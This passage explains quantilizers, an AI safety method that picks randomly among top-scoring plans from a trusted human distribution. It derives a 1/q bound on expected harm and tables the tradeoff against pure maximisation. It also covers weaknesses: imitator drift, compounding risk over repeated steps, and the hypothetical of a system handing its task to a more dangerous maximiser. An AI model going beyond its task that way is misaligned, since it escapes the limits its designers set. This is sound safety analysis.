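Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the search without requiring the value concept to be accurate for any particular plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a person and a system that maximises its score. The designers start with a trusted distribution γ over plans, perhaps those that experienced staff would propose. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those plans at random, with probability proportional to γ.

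Let h(a) be the harm done by plan a, which can't be negative. Each plan that the quantilizer keeps has probability γ(a)/q, and every other plan has probability zero. Therefore

expected harm = Σ h(a)γ(a)/q over the plans kept ≤ (1/q) × Σ h(a)γ(a) over all plans.

The last sum is the expected harm of picking a plan directly from γ. With q at 1 per cent, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that. If 1 in 10,000 of the staff's plans would cause a disaster, the quantilizer's plan causes one at most 1 per cent of the time. The bound holds even if the value concept ranks every disastrous plan above every good one.

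This is the density-ratio bound with R equal to 1/q. Any method that never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ satisfies the same bound. The quantilizer has the highest expected score of these methods because it gives the best-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

In practice, a developer could draw 10,000 plans from γ, rank them, and pick one at random from the top 100. The table compares ways of choosing from these plans when 1 in 10,000 is disastrous.

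| How the system picks | Average rank of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | about 5,000 | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10 per cent | about 500 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1 per cent | about 50 | 1% |
| The highest-scoring plan | 1 | 63% |

The second column shows what a quantilizer gives up. With q at 1 per cent, a brilliant plan that staff would propose one time in a million has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. A critic has argued that a quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimiser whose plan must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, fewer than 7 here. A quantilizer can reliably improve on what people usually do, but it is unlikely to find a cure that no one would have thought of.

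*When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilization works best when some fairly common plans are much better than the typical one. Otherwise, imitation (taking a random plan from γ) is usually better. For the fruit section, the staff's better ideas about displays and orders may well be good enough.

### What the trusted distribution must satisfy

The guarantee depends on the harm rate of γ, the share of its plans that are disastrous. By the rule of 3/N, showing that this share is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 plans without a disaster, and the people judging the plans must be able to recognise a disaster. They may miss it if the harm comes years later or affects people they never meet. The pointers problem therefore remains, but it is now about whether people can recognise disasters among ordinary plans, and average-case agreement over those plans is enough.

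Developers must also measure the distribution the system samples from. They will probably train a network to imitate the staff, and the imitator may produce disastrous plans that no employee would propose. If 1 in 1,000 of its plans is disastrous, the bound at q = 1 per cent rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The imitator may also propose plans that are safe only when an experienced person carries them out and stops if something looks wrong.

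Repeated use weakens the protection, whatever the failure rate, and the danger is greater when steps are harmful only in combination. If a quantilizer chooses each of three steps separately from the top 1 per cent, a particular sequence can become up to a million (100³) times as likely as under γ. Choosing whole three-step plans at once limits the factor to 100. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

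Finally, γ has to make it very rare for the system to hand its task to a more dangerous system. A system told only to do well enough might build a maximiser, since that would be effective. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if γ makes that very improbable. A γ based on the fruit section staff's proposals would almost never include building a maximiser, but one based on AI developers' plans might include it quite often.
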